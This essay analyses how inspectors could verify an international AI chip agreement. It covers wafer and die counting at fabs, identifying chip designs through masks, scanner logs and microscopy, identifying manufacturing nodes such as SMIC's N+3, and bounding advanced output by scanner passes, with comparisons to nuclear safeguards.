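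Another advantage of uranium accounts is that inspectors can check the amount of uranium-235 as well as the total weight of uranium. This comparison with wafers does not come from a published source, and the figures in the following example are invented. An enrichment plant takes in 5.4 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 38.5 kg of uranium-235. The operator secretly enriches some of it to 90%, removes 27.8 kg of the enriched uranium (one significant quantity), and replaces it with the same weight of depleted uranium. The total weight of uranium still balances, but the uranium-235 account is about 25 kg short. Enrichment moves uranium-235 between containers without making any more of it, so inspectors can compare the total amount in the product and leftovers with the amount that came in.

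Suppose a fab starts 50,000 wafers and secretly prints an accelerator design on 2,000 of them, while reporting that all 50,000 carry phone chips. All the wafers enter and leave as reported, so the balance closes. Inspectors have no second quantity to check, because the danger comes from the processing and not from any ingredient that entered the fab with the silicon. They could ask the fab to keep a separate account for each design, but they would then need a way to verify which design each wafer carries.

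### Does AI have an input that anyone can control?

Some critics reject the nuclear comparison for all chips, not only wafers. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that some people can keep others from getting. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, and a group of suppliers can restrict access to these materials. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere.

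Horowitz and Kahn accept that chips come closest to being such an input and that a few companies dominate their production, but they give three reasons why this isn't enough. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced NVIDIA chips into China despite tight export controls. Current suppliers' lead is temporary, since Chinese companies have strong incentives to catch up and expertise in slightly less advanced chips is already spreading. Better algorithms and model designs can also make up for weaker hardware. Horowitz and Kahn would rather model AI governance on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

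Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce because extracting plutonium from spent fuel and enriching uranium are difficult, and few states have the plants to do it. Horowitz and Kahn call them specialised minerals that are not widely available, but neither is mined. Advanced chips are scarce for a similar reason, so part of the contrast with nuclear material is overstated. Finished accelerators correspond to enriched uranium, and silicon corresponds to uranium ore.

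Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, are also sceptical of the nuclear model but agree on this point. They note that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs, and that computing power is one aspect of AI that governments can control. In their view, the comparison fails later, when inspectors have to tell peaceful uses from harmful ones. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can treat bomb-grade enrichment as a warning sign. AI has no such dividing line, because a system that helps design medicines might also help design a nerve agent.

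That is a serious problem for an agreement that restricts what people do with AI, but less so for one that limits the number of accelerators. The limit itself defines a violation, so inspectors only have to determine whether a country has exceeded it.

Another objection is that controlling AI chips would intrude on many more people than controlling uranium does. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch the power plants and ignore the people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and there is no proven way to single out the dangerous ones without looking into what ordinary users are doing. This is a good argument against monitoring all computing, but a weaker one against counting wafers, which affects manufacturers and ends at the factory. However, a count avoids intruding on users because it reveals nothing about them, so the objection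 applies again if an agreement also has to establish what the chips are doing.

The usual reply to doubts about excludability is that the supply chain is extremely concentrated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and several other proposals rely on this concentration, and *How to Catch a GPU* gives the details. TSMC dominates advanced packaging as well as fabrication. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest layers. If tracking broke down, governments could, as a last resort, halt production at these companies.

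The reply is convincing for today's most advanced chips, and the smuggling cases don't refute it. The smuggled chips came from known factories, so a production count would have included them. They went missing later, which is a reason to follow chips beyond the fab as well. The point about catching up is stronger. SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, already makes AI processors for Huawei without EUV machines. *How to Catch a GPU* claims only that its measures are sufficient "as of today", and expects secret fabs for frontier AI chips to remain infeasible in the coming years. If an agreement has to cover less advanced chips, it also has to cover more fabs, and the advantage of concentrated production shrinks.

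This concentration is in the machines, the memory, the packaging and a handful of fabs, not in the silicon itself. The reply therefore supports counting wafers at those fabs, but gives little reason to count every wafer in the world.

### Where to count

INFCIRC/153 defines a key measurement point as a place where nuclear material is in a form that inspectors can measure. A chip supply chain has at least four candidate points. The following comparison is based on how fabs operate, not on a proposal.

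| Counting point | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers bought | Deliveries to an undeclared fab, or more wafers than a declared fab reports starting | Old stockpiles, reused wafers and everything the fab prints |
| Wafers started | Production above a declared level, about three months before the chips are ready | The design, and what happens to each wafer later |
| Wafers finished | Wafers that disappeared from the line | The number of working dies, and the design unless someone examines it |
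| Dies shipped | The declared output of each product | Good dies that the operator reports as defective |

Counting blank wafers would be fairly simple, because five companies make most of the world's 300 mm wafers. Baker suggests monitoring fab suppliers' sales to look for secret fabs, and known fabs' purchases to look for secret production. But fabs buy many wafers only to test and adjust their machines, and they can often strip, polish and reuse these wafers. An operator could report product wafers as test wafers, and a count of purchases would not show whether a wafer went through the line more than once. Inspectors would need to know the test wafers' codes and what eventually happened to those wafers, as well as the total.

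Counting wafer starts gives the earliest warning of overproduction at a declared fab. If an agreement allows 50,000 starts a month and the fab begins 60,000, inspectors have about three months to act before the extra wafers are finished. Counting shipped dies doesn't give this early warning, but it measures something much closer to what the agreement is meant to limit.

Die counts also depend on the operator reporting yield honestly. If 1,000 finished wafers hold 60 large dies each, an operator who reports a 50% yield would declare 30,000 of the 60,000 dies good. If the real yield is 80%, 48,000 are good, and 18,000 can leave unreported. Inspectors can at least insist on seeing the 30,000 supposed rejects, but they need the number of finished wafers and the size of the dies to know how many to ask for.

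Counting at more than one point also lets inspectors compare the records of different companies. The IAEA does this when nuclear material moves between plants, and uses the term "shipper/receiver difference" for any gap between what the sender reports and what the receiver measures. Some difference is normal with uranium because both sides measure imperfectly, but wafers can be counted exactly, so the difference should be zero. If a fab reports sending 48,200 finished wafers to a packaging company that reports receiving 47,900, someone has to account for the other 300. The comparison is weaker if one company owns both plants, since it can adjust both sets of records.

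To check for wafers that leave without appearing in either set, Baker suggests continuously monitoring everything that passes through a fab's gates, as arms inspectors have done at missile factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a documented chain of custody for components as they move between companies, plus cameras and employee interviews at the fabs.

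Published industry figures can't replace any of these counts. The OECD's figures for "wafer starts per month" measure how many wafers a fab could process rather than how many it actually processed. They also convert all wafers into 200 mm equivalents. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer, so a fab with a capacity of 50,000 300 mm wafers is listed at 112,500. Many entries are estimates by data companies, and the OECD thinks the data probably understate China's capacity.

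For a fab that might make accelerators, the best choice is to count wafers at the start and finish of production, and use purchases and packaging records as checks. The starting count shows how much the fab has committed to production, and the finish is the earliest point at which the wafer has its whole pattern and is still in one piece. The draft treaty on superintelligence, which also starts its monitoring at fabrication, leaves the sale of advanced non-AI chips unrestricted. Since one fab can make AI and non-AI chips on identical wafers, the treaty's inspectors would have to know which design each wafer carries.

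## Establishing which chip design a wafer carries

A fab can switch from phone processors to AI accelerators without rebuilding, as long as both designs use the same manufacturing process. The fab's software assigns each box of wafers a list of steps, and each printing step specifies a mask. When the box reaches a lithography scanner, the transport system fetches that mask from a store and the scanner swaps it for the previous one. Large contract fabs swap masks all day because boxes for different customers share the same machines.

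How a wafer start counts under an AI agreement therefore depends on which mask set the fab uses. Mask sets are easier to track than wafers. A set for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars and takes weeks to make, and a fab can't print the design without the full set.

### A thousand wafers of each

Two chips from 2022, both made by TSMC on versions of its 5-nanometre process, show how much the masks matter. Apple's A16, a phone processor, has a die of about 113 square millimetres, and Apple rates its AI unit at about 17 trillion operations per second. The H100's die is about seven times as large. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives totals for 16 H100s of 15,824 trillion operations per second and 1,280 GB of memory, or 989 trillion operations per second and 80 GB each.

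The comparison below uses the same formulas as before, with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and assumes that Apple's figure refers to 16-bit numbers. In each range, the lower value counts only dies with no defects, and the higher value also counts dies with one defect.

| | A16 phone processor | H100 accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 563 | 63 |
| Usable dies from 1,000 wafers | 503,000 to 560,000 | 28,000 to 50,000 |
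| Operations per second, each | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Operations per second, all usable dies | 0.9 to 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 2.8 to 5.0 × 10¹⁹ |

A wafer of H100 accelerators has only three to five times the total peak speed of a wafer of A16 phone chips. An H100 is nearly 60 times as fast as an A16, but a wafer holds nine times as many A16s, and a larger share of them work.

For training a large model, the gap is far wider. An H100 can exchange data with other H100s at hundreds of gigabytes per second. An A16 has about 6 GB of slower memory and no comparable link to other A16s, so half a million of them couldn't share a training run at anywhere near their combined speed. This disadvantage is hard to express as a single number because it depends on the model and on how much effort someone puts into working around it.

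The draft treaty measures computing capacity by operations per second and argues that memory matters less. By that measure, the thousand phone wafers equal about 9,000 H100s. Phone owners would not breach the treaty, partly because its definition of a cluster involves connections of 25 gigabits per second between machines, faster than internet connections outside data centres. But an inspector who converted phone wafers into H100s by operations per second alone would greatly overstate their usefulness for training. A thousand wafers of phone modems, by contrast, would add almost no AI computing power.

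### What shows on a bare wafer

According to the draft treaty's notes, the processes used for AI chips also produce smartphone chips, but the chips themselves are "easily differentiated". The notes list two features of current AI chips: a large amount of HBM and specialised units for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computing in AI models.

This is a fair description of most finished accelerators. But the same notes also say that there is no bright line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and that a chip's function is difficult to discern from the outside. The treaty leaves the exact definition of an AI chip, and the monitoring methods, to a future annex. These statements are compatible if "easily" applies to someone who can look inside today's typical products. They give less support to the idea that an inspector could sort wafers in a fab.

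A bare processor wafer has no HBM on it, because the packaging plant attaches the memory later, during advanced packaging. The wafer may have the circuitry that will connect to HBM, normally along the edges of each die. An expert can recognise this circuitry, but it doesn't reveal how much memory the plant will attach. Some network and scientific processors also have it, while Groq's AI chip uses no HBM and keeps its data in memory built into the processor die.

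The wafer's matrix units lie under more than a dozen layers of wiring, so an ordinary camera can't see them from above. Their presence alone also proves little, because the AI unit in a phone processor is largely made of them. An inspector would have to know how many there are and how much of the die they fill.

Die size is the easiest thing to check on a bare wafer. A wafer of H100s carries about 60 large dies and a wafer of A16s more than 500 small ones, and anyone can see the difference at a glance. Some network switches and server processors also have very large dies, so a wafer of large dies would justify a closer look but would not prove a violation.

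### Small dies and shared dies

Die size is not a reliable guide when designers build an accelerator from many small dies. AMD's 2023 MI300X has eight computing dies of about 115 square millimetres each, almost the same size as the A16. They sit on four larger base dies, which connect them to the HBM. The computing dies hold the matrix units and the base dies hold the memory circuitry, so neither kind of wafer has both features in the draft treaty's notes.

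At the same defect density, 1,000 wafers of computing dies would yield about 492,000 flawless ones, enough for 61,500 accelerators before packaging losses. AMD rates each accelerator at about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so their combined speed would be 8 × 10¹⁹, about nine times that of the flawless A16s from 1,000 wafers. The base dies would take roughly another 2,000 wafers on an older process. Inspectors who knew only the number and size of the dies could mistake the computing wafers for phone wafers.

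The arrangement also complicates record-keeping. TechWorks' *Securing the Silicon Supply Chain* points out that a single-die chip has one manufacturer and one mask set, while a package of several dies may combine parts from different fabs, processes and countries. Each die in such a package therefore needs its own identity, and checking only the package is not enough. For an AI agreement, someone would have to register which dies belong together and how many of each go into one accelerator.

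Other dies go into more than one product. NVIDIA uses the AD102, a large die, in both the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, and the L40S, which it sells to data centres for AI. Neither product has HBM. An inspector could correctly identify every AD102 wafer and still not know how many of the chips would run AI models. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves consumer graphics chips out of its analysis and defers to further research the question of whether they could be used to break an agreement.

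An agreement could avoid arguments over what counts as an AI chip by counting every die above a certain speed, whatever its product name. The draft treaty takes this approach to clusters in data centres. In a fab, this approach would also count gaming chips, which would make the count more complete but give inspectors many more legitimate chips to follow.

### From the design file to the wafer

A chip design reaches the fab as a layout file that lists the shapes on every layer, usually in GDSII format. According to HiPEAC, a European network for computing research, a design house usually produces the layout and the chip manufacturer makes the masks from it. Inspectors could check each link between the file and the finished wafer. The following checks are based on how fabs operate, and no published proposal sets them out in this form.

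The first link is a register of design files. Before production, a designer could give the inspectors each file or only its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. If inspectors later gain access to the file, they can confirm that it is the one the designer registered. They cannot learn what the chip does from the fingerprint alone.

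Next, inspectors could inventory the masks and compare them with the registered files. Mask makers already do a similar comparison to look for defects. It doesn't damage the mask, and the shapes are easier to see than on the wafer because they are typically four times larger. However, mask makers distort the shapes to compensate for blurring in the scanner, so a correct mask doesn't match the layout exactly. Inspectors would need to know these corrections, which are among the manufacturer's secrets.

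A scanner's exposure log records which mask was used on which wafer, and when. Since an H100 fills almost the whole area that a scanner can print at once, each die takes one exposure per mask. If the logs for one essential layer show 63,000 exposures with H100 masks, the fab printed at most 63,000 H100 dies. This gives inspectors a count for a particular design, which is much more informative than a count of wafer starts.

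The logs belong to the operator, so inspectors would have to compare them with other evidence, such as the movements of masks in and out of storage. Making an advanced wafer takes dozens of masks, and the logs have an entry for each use. A false account would have to be consistent across all these entries, but even consistent records are weaker evidence than examining the wafer itself.

Fabs also photograph wafers automatically to find defects. Inspectors could use their own camera to compare every finished wafer with a reference picture of the registered design. The picture would show the size of the dies and the pattern of contacts on top, but not the circuits underneath. This would be quick and leave the wafers intact, so it suits a first check on the whole output.

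*ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021) is a patent on a method meant to reveal more about a chip before it is finished. The method builds a three-dimensional image from measurements that the fab takes during production and compares it with an image built from the design file. It is designed to detect masks that someone has swapped or added, which is close to what a treaty inspector needs. The patent does not establish how often the method works, and the inspector would have to trust the fab's measuring instruments.

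### Comparing real chips with their design files

The most direct check is to take a chip apart and compare its circuits with the file. Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues tested how well this works in an experiment they presented in 2023. They were studying hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip, not AI agreements.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the procedure. Moos had designed four chips during doctoral research, at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The team couldn't alter the finished chips, so Moos made small changes to the design files. The rest of the team prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods, took several thousand electron-microscope images of the lowest layers, and searched for differences between the images and the edited files without knowing what Moos had changed or where. They compared standard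 cells, the small ready-made blocks that carry out logical operations.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, missing three at 28 nanometres and none at 90, 65 or 40. The software also flagged about 500 unchanged cells out of more than 1.5 million. At 28 nanometres, a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells, and the team hoped that cleaner conditions and better microscopes would help.

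Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images with a different method. They averaged up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise, and compared the positions of the vias, the vertical connections between layers. This method found all the changes in the original test, with fewer false alarms on three of the chips but more on the 65-nanometre one, where bright spots in the images looked like vias.

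Dorschel and colleagues also found that better images would solve only part of the problem. At 28 nanometres, different cells resemble each other more closely, and five pairs of cells with different functions had identical via patterns. They expect cells to be even harder to tell apart in more advanced processes. Designers can avoid the lookalike cells, and excluding them from a 28-nanometre test design increased its area by only 0.013%.

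These results are more encouraging for an AI agreement than the missed changes suggest. A phone processor and an accelerator differ almost everywhere, so telling them apart doesn't require finding one altered cell among hundreds of thousands. Even blurred images should show large arrays of matrix units. Nobody has demonstrated this on 5-nanometre wafers under treaty conditions, but commercial laboratories routinely identify the main blocks of advanced chips. In 2024, one such examination found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei accelerator and led to the Sophgo case, in which the main question was who had ordered the chips.

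Some agreements would need the finer comparison. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips with a built-in mechanism that proves how their owners use them, or that disables the chips unless a trusted body renews a licence. If an agreement relied on such chips, inspectors would have to establish that the mechanism is present and unaltered. A few changed cells could then matter a great deal, and the difficulties at 28 nanometres would be a serious warning about 5-nanometre chips.

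The electron-microscope method also destroys the chips and requires expensive equipment and many hours of work. X-ray methods can leave a chip intact, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, these methods either require a particle accelerator or have limited resolution. Inspectors could therefore use microscopes only on a sample of wafers, and would need the records and cameras to connect the sample to the other wafers.

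### When the designer may be lying

Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design is trustworthy when it leaves the designer and that any tampering happens afterwards. This is reasonable for a company that sends its design to another company's fab, but in an AI agreement, one government may control both the designer and the fab. The file, the masks and the chip could then all match even if the chip is falsely labelled a "phone processor". Inspectors therefore need someone to work out from the file what the chip can do, as well as to compare the chip with the file.

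Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, consider a broader range of threats, from design through manufacturing. They conclude that no single countermeasure gives enough protection and recommend several layers of checks, which would be more thorough for chips where a successful attack would do more harm.

Tiers of inspection make sense for fabs, since nobody could take apart samples of every chip in the world. But an AI agreement shouldn't base the tier on the product the operator declares, because a false declaration would then also lead to a lighter inspection. Basing it on what the production line can make would be safer. Every design on a line that can make accelerators would get at least a basic check of its file and masks, and designs with many matrix units or fast links would get a closer examination.

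Scher proposes starting earlier, with the software engineers use to design chips. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA could help confirm that customers aren't using their tools for prohibited work. To prepare a chip for a particular fab, designers also need its process design kit, a package of rules and components specific to the fab's process. Fabs could give these kits only to approved organisations. Scher intends both measures for agreements that restrict research on better chips. A list of kit recipients would also help inspectors judge whether a fab's register of designs is complete, but it wouldn't show which of those designs is on a particular wafer.

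Scher also suggests working with the few companies that make cutting-edge chips, since they can see much of their customers' designs. This is most useful where the manufacturer is independent of the designer and has its own reasons to cooperate, and less useful where a state could instruct both.

Most proposals don't yet include the access these checks require. Six of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* compares would track chip production, but only three include inspections inside fabs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, one of the three, rates physical inspection of fabs as highly feasible within a year, but lists evaluating chip designs as a separate measure.

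A complete ban on new AI chips would still require identifying chip designs. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, presents such a ban as a fallback if monitoring and anti-smuggling measures are not feasible. It acknowledges that someone would still have to confirm that fabs were making only non-AI chips.

### Who would see the designs

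A layout file for a leading accelerator takes years to produce and is very valuable to competitors. The fab usually holds it under a confidentiality agreement, so inspectors need the fab's consent and either the designer's consent or a law that overrides the agreement. Comparing the file with a mask also exposes the manufacturer's secrets. Under the draft treaty, the inspectors could come from the United States and China, whose companies compete in both design and manufacturing.

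The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a verification scheme reasonable for low-sensitivity data may be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. Chip layouts are closer in sensitivity to the formula, which is probably the best argument for relying on a wafer count alone, since a count exposes no designs.

The secrecy argument is weaker for chips that are already on sale. Anyone who can buy an accelerator can pay a laboratory to take it apart, so an inspector would learn little that a competitor couldn't. The sensitive cases are unreleased products, chips for military or intelligence agencies, and layout files, which are far easier to copy than a physical chip. An agreement could reduce the risk to secrets by letting inspectors examine dies and masks on site while the owners keep the full layout files.

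Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral third-party authorities and ways of sharing data that preserve privacy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes something similar for chips with built-in controls, with a small group of experts from each country examining the designs and a few randomly selected chips under strict information security. A neutral body would spare companies from handing their designs directly to a rival. But if it kept copies of every advanced design, it would be an extremely attractive target for spies. It would be better for the body to report its findings and keep as little of the evidence as possible.

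Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem with warheads, whose shape and composition are secret. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure plutonium in a sealed container and display only whether it passed agreed tests. Engineers call this an information barrier. A similar machine could check wafers by comparing an image of the die with the registered file and reporting only whether they match, or whether the number of matrix units exceeds an agreed limit. Both sides would have to trust the machine, and the three parties never put their nuclear version into routine use.

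Chip companies have their own reasons to want better evidence of where chips come from. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) describes a proposal by AMD's Prabhu Jayanna for records that prove where a device came from, how it was built and whether anyone has altered it since. Customers want such records to guard against counterfeits and tampering. Inspectors could use the same records to trace a die to its wafer and mask set, and companies might object less to sharing records they already keep for customers.

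## Establishing which manufacturing process a wafer received

To find out which design a wafer carries, inspectors have to examine layouts, masks or circuits that companies guard closely. They could do less of this if they first established which manufacturing process each wafer went through, which they can't learn from a count of wafer starts. For example, if 45,000 of a fab's 50,000 monthly wafers went through a 28-nanometre process, those wafers almost certainly don't carry modern AI accelerators, so inspectors could concentrate on the other 5,000.

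### What a fab can change after a wafer start

During a wafer's first steps, which are mostly cleaning and growing thin films, the fab can still use its software to switch the wafer to a different process. Fewer processes remain possible once a scanner has printed the first fine layers, because those layers form the transistors and set their spacing.

The remaining steps take about three months, and different nodes share much of the equipment. The same furnaces, cleaning baths, polishing machines and even scanners can process 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre wafers on the same day. An inspector who lists the machines in a fab learns which processes it could run, but not how many wafers went through each.

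Fabs also hold wafers partway through production, for instance when a machine breaks down or a customer postpones an order. Some keep half-finished wafers in stock to deliver faster. A wafer started in January may therefore come out in April or December, or another plant may finish it. The material balance still closes, because held wafers count as closing stock. But an operator could build up a large stock of part-finished advanced wafers and complete them quickly if the agreement broke down.

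### A node is what the manufacturer calls it

The example of SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, shows why an inspector can't rely much on node labels. SMIC had published no roadmap identifying its latest nodes, according to *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* by TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart. SMIC also doesn't explicitly describe any of its plants as "advanced", an executive told Nikkei Asia in *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. When Huawei launched a phone with its new Kirin 9030 processor in 2025, observers guessed that SMIC had used a 5-nanometre process, a 6-nanometre process, or an improved version of N+2, its second-generation 7-nanometre process. TechInsights measured the chip's structures and reported in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that SMIC had used N+3, the next version of N+2.

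Physical analysis can identify a process that the manufacturer won't name, but the result depends on what the analyst measures. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined cross-sections of the SMIC-made Kirin 9030 Pro under an electron microscope. Its finest metal lines repeat every 32.5 nanometres, compared with 36 nanometres in Intel's latest laptop processors, which puts SMIC ahead of Intel on that measure. But SMIC is far behind on transistor density, with about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, 38% fewer than the densest version of Intel's process. That density is about the same as that of TSMC's N6, which is several generations old.

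An agreement would do better to define advanced processes by density than by node name or a single dimension. Ahmad and Wagner calculate density from the areas of two standard circuits, a simple logic gate (weighted 60%) and a storage cell (weighted 40%). Inspectors could apply the same formula to any manufacturer's chips, although they would have to cut some open.

A chipmaker can also bring a node to new plants. SMIC developed its advanced production in Shanghai and then copied the approach to its plants in Beijing, according to Nikkei Asia. Hua Hong, a Chinese company that used to concentrate on older kinds of chips, was preparing 7-nanometre production at its Huali fab in Shanghai in March 2026, according to a Reuters report summarised in Trivium China's *Hua Hong eyes 7nm chip production* (2026). Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government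 told it to. Inspectors who visited only the fabs on a two-year-old list of advanced plants would have missed Huali.

Even within one company, the product mix changes from quarter to quarter. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC reallocated capacity because demand from Chinese customers grew faster than demand from other customers. SMIC's co-chief executive also reported strong demand for "AI-related" chips, but the examples were power-control chips, specialty memory and controllers, not accelerators.

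### Printing fine lines with older scanners

SMIC has no EUV scanners, so it relies on immersion scanners, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a film of water and can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. To print lines 32 nanometres apart, a fab can expose the same layer several times with different masks, placing each new set of lines between the earlier ones.

A fab can also print only some of the lines and create the rest by depositing and etching films. In Ahmad and Wagner's reconstruction of N+3, this is how SMIC forms the fins, the thin upright ridges that carry current in each transistor:

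1. A scanner prints guide lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. Other machines coat the sides of each guide line with a thin film and then remove the line itself. This leaves two narrow walls where there was one line, so the spacing falls to 64 nanometres.
3. The fab uses those walls as new guide lines and repeats the coating and removal, which brings the spacing down to 32 nanometres.

Further exposures then cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap. According to heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, SMIC exposes single layers up to four times. That may be true of some layers, but Ahmad and Wagner say a single exposure is enough to lay down the whole grid of fins.

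Either way, the wafer spends more time in machines and more can go wrong. Each extra exposure has to line up with the earlier ones, and ASML is not allowed to sell China its most accurate scanners, as heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* explains.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so the evidence is indirect. TrendForce, a market research firm, described N+2 as still the most stable and highest-yielding of China's advanced processes, which suggests that N+3 had not caught up. Huawei's Ascend 950 accelerator has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres, while its predecessor had two of about 665, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies. Under the Poisson model, with an assumed 0.3 defects per square centimetre, only 14% of the larger dies would be free of defects, compared with 30% of the smaller ones.

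Estimates of advanced capacity also disagree. Nikkei Asia, citing people briefed on the plans, put China's current output of relatively advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had given what it called a conservative estimate of 45,000 wafers a month for SMIC alone by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. Part of the gap may come from comparing output with capacity, or from different definitions of "advanced". The lower figure fits better with the shortage described in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026), though large enough demand could cause a shortage at the higher one too.

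SMIC's published totals can't show whether it is secretly making advanced chips. AnySilicon gives its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 as about 1.097 million wafers a month in 200 mm equivalents, or roughly 488,000 at 300 mm. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity that quarter. The unused 6.3% equals about 31,000 wafers a month at 300 mm, more than Nikkei Asia's figure for all of China's advanced output. Much of the idle equipment probably can't make advanced chips, but the company-wide figure doesn't show how much of it can.

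### Separative work

Inspectors of uranium enrichment plants face a similar problem. The weight of uranium that goes in doesn't show how far the plant enriched it. That depends on separative work, a measure of the effort needed to split uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and leftovers, called tails, with less. The formula is:

separative work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

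F, P and T are the weights of the feed, product and tails, and f, p and t are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The function V gives the value of a kilogram of uranium based on its enrichment, so separative work is the value the plant has added. If the weights are in kilograms, separative work is in separative work units (SWU).

Suppose a plant takes in 6.07 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and leaves tails of 0.3%.

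| What the plant makes | Product (kg) | Separative work (SWU) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel, 5% uranium-235 | 530 | 3,800 |
| Bomb-grade uranium, 90% uranium-235 | 27.8 | 5,400 |

The feed is the same in both rows, but only the second product is a significant quantity. Inspectors can therefore use separative work to set a limit on production that they can't get from the weight of the feed. A plant that could do only 1,000 SWU a year would need more than five years to make the 27.8 kg from natural uranium.

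The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited enrichment capacity as well as the uranium stockpile. It allowed Iran to enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of an early type. Each did somewhat less than one separative work unit (SWU) a year, so together they would have needed more than a year to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium.

The table also shows why negotiators care about stocks of reactor fuel. Making the 530 kg of 5% uranium takes about 70% of the work needed for the bomb-grade product. Part-finished wafers raise a similar concern. In N+3, the transistors and the lowest metal layers need the most difficult printing, while ordinary methods can print the much wider lines of the upper layers. If a fab held its wafers after the lowest metal layers, it would already have done most of the difficult printing. A wafer account should therefore list held wafers by the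 last manufacturing step completed.

### Counting passes through the scanner

The nearest thing to separative work in a fab is the number of critical scanner passes. In each pass, a scanner prints one mask across a whole wafer. A pass is critical if the layer is fine enough to need one of the fab's best scanners. This comparison and the calculations below do not come from a published proposal.

The number of wafers that one scanner can support is:

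wafers per month = passes per hour × hours per month × availability / critical passes per wafer

A scanner that makes 160 passes an hour and is available 80% of the time makes 92,160 passes in a 30-day month. If each wafer needs 20 critical passes, that is enough for about 4,600 wafers. The availability and the number of passes per wafer are illustrative, but the rate of 160 matches ASML's rating for an EUV scanner of a few years ago. ASML rates the NXT:1980Di, an immersion scanner of the kind Chinese fabs have been able to buy, at 275 wafers an hour, although working fabs often fall short of such ratings.

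| Passes per hour | Availability | Critical passes per wafer | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80% | 20 | 4,600 |
| 160 | 80% | 40 | 2,300 |
| 275 | 80% | 20 | 7,900 |
| 275 | 100% | 20 | 9,900 |

An inspector who wants a safe upper bound should use the last row, or values close to it, unless firm evidence shows that the scanner is slower or the process needs more passes.

Under the first row's assumptions, about five scanners could support the 20,000 advanced wafers in Nikkei Asia's estimate, and about 13 could support the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis expected. Inspectors could track that many machines by serial number. But because so few are needed, two or three undeclared scanners could support thousands of advanced wafers a month, provided the fab had enough of the other equipment.

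Each advanced wafer also displaces more than one older wafer. If a 28-nanometre wafer needs 5 critical passes and an advanced one needs 20, a fab with fully occupied scanners has to give up 4,000 older wafers to make 1,000 advanced ones, so its total wafer starts would fall by 3,000. In a full fab, a steady wafer count is therefore some evidence that the operator has not moved production to a more advanced node.

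The strength of this evidence depends on how much spare capacity the scanners have. Suppose the example fab declares that all 50,000 of its monthly wafers are 28-nanometre, which requires 250,000 passes. Its three suitable scanners can make about 276,000 passes a month if each makes 160 an hour. Each wafer that secretly gets the advanced process needs 15 extra passes, so the spare capacity allows about 1,800 advanced wafers. If each scanner actually makes 275 passes an hour, it allows about 15,000. Inspectors who know only the number of scanners can't rule out a large violation, so they also need to know how many passes the scanners made.

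### Who keeps the record

The fab's process logs would reveal the most. They list each wafer's steps, machines and settings, including the film and etching steps that multiply lines without a scanner. If the logs were accurate, an inspector could tell a 28-nanometre wafer from an N+3 wafer long before either was finished. But the operator controls the logs, and the settings are among a chip manufacturer's most valuable secrets. SMIC licenses this kind of knowledge to Hua Hong, and an inspector from a rival country would see it without paying.

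A counter on each scanner would reveal much less about the recipe. Scanners record how many wafers they process, and their lasers record how many pulses they fire, because parts wear out with use. Laser suppliers often schedule maintenance by pulse count, so they may have their own records, which inspectors could compare with the fab's.

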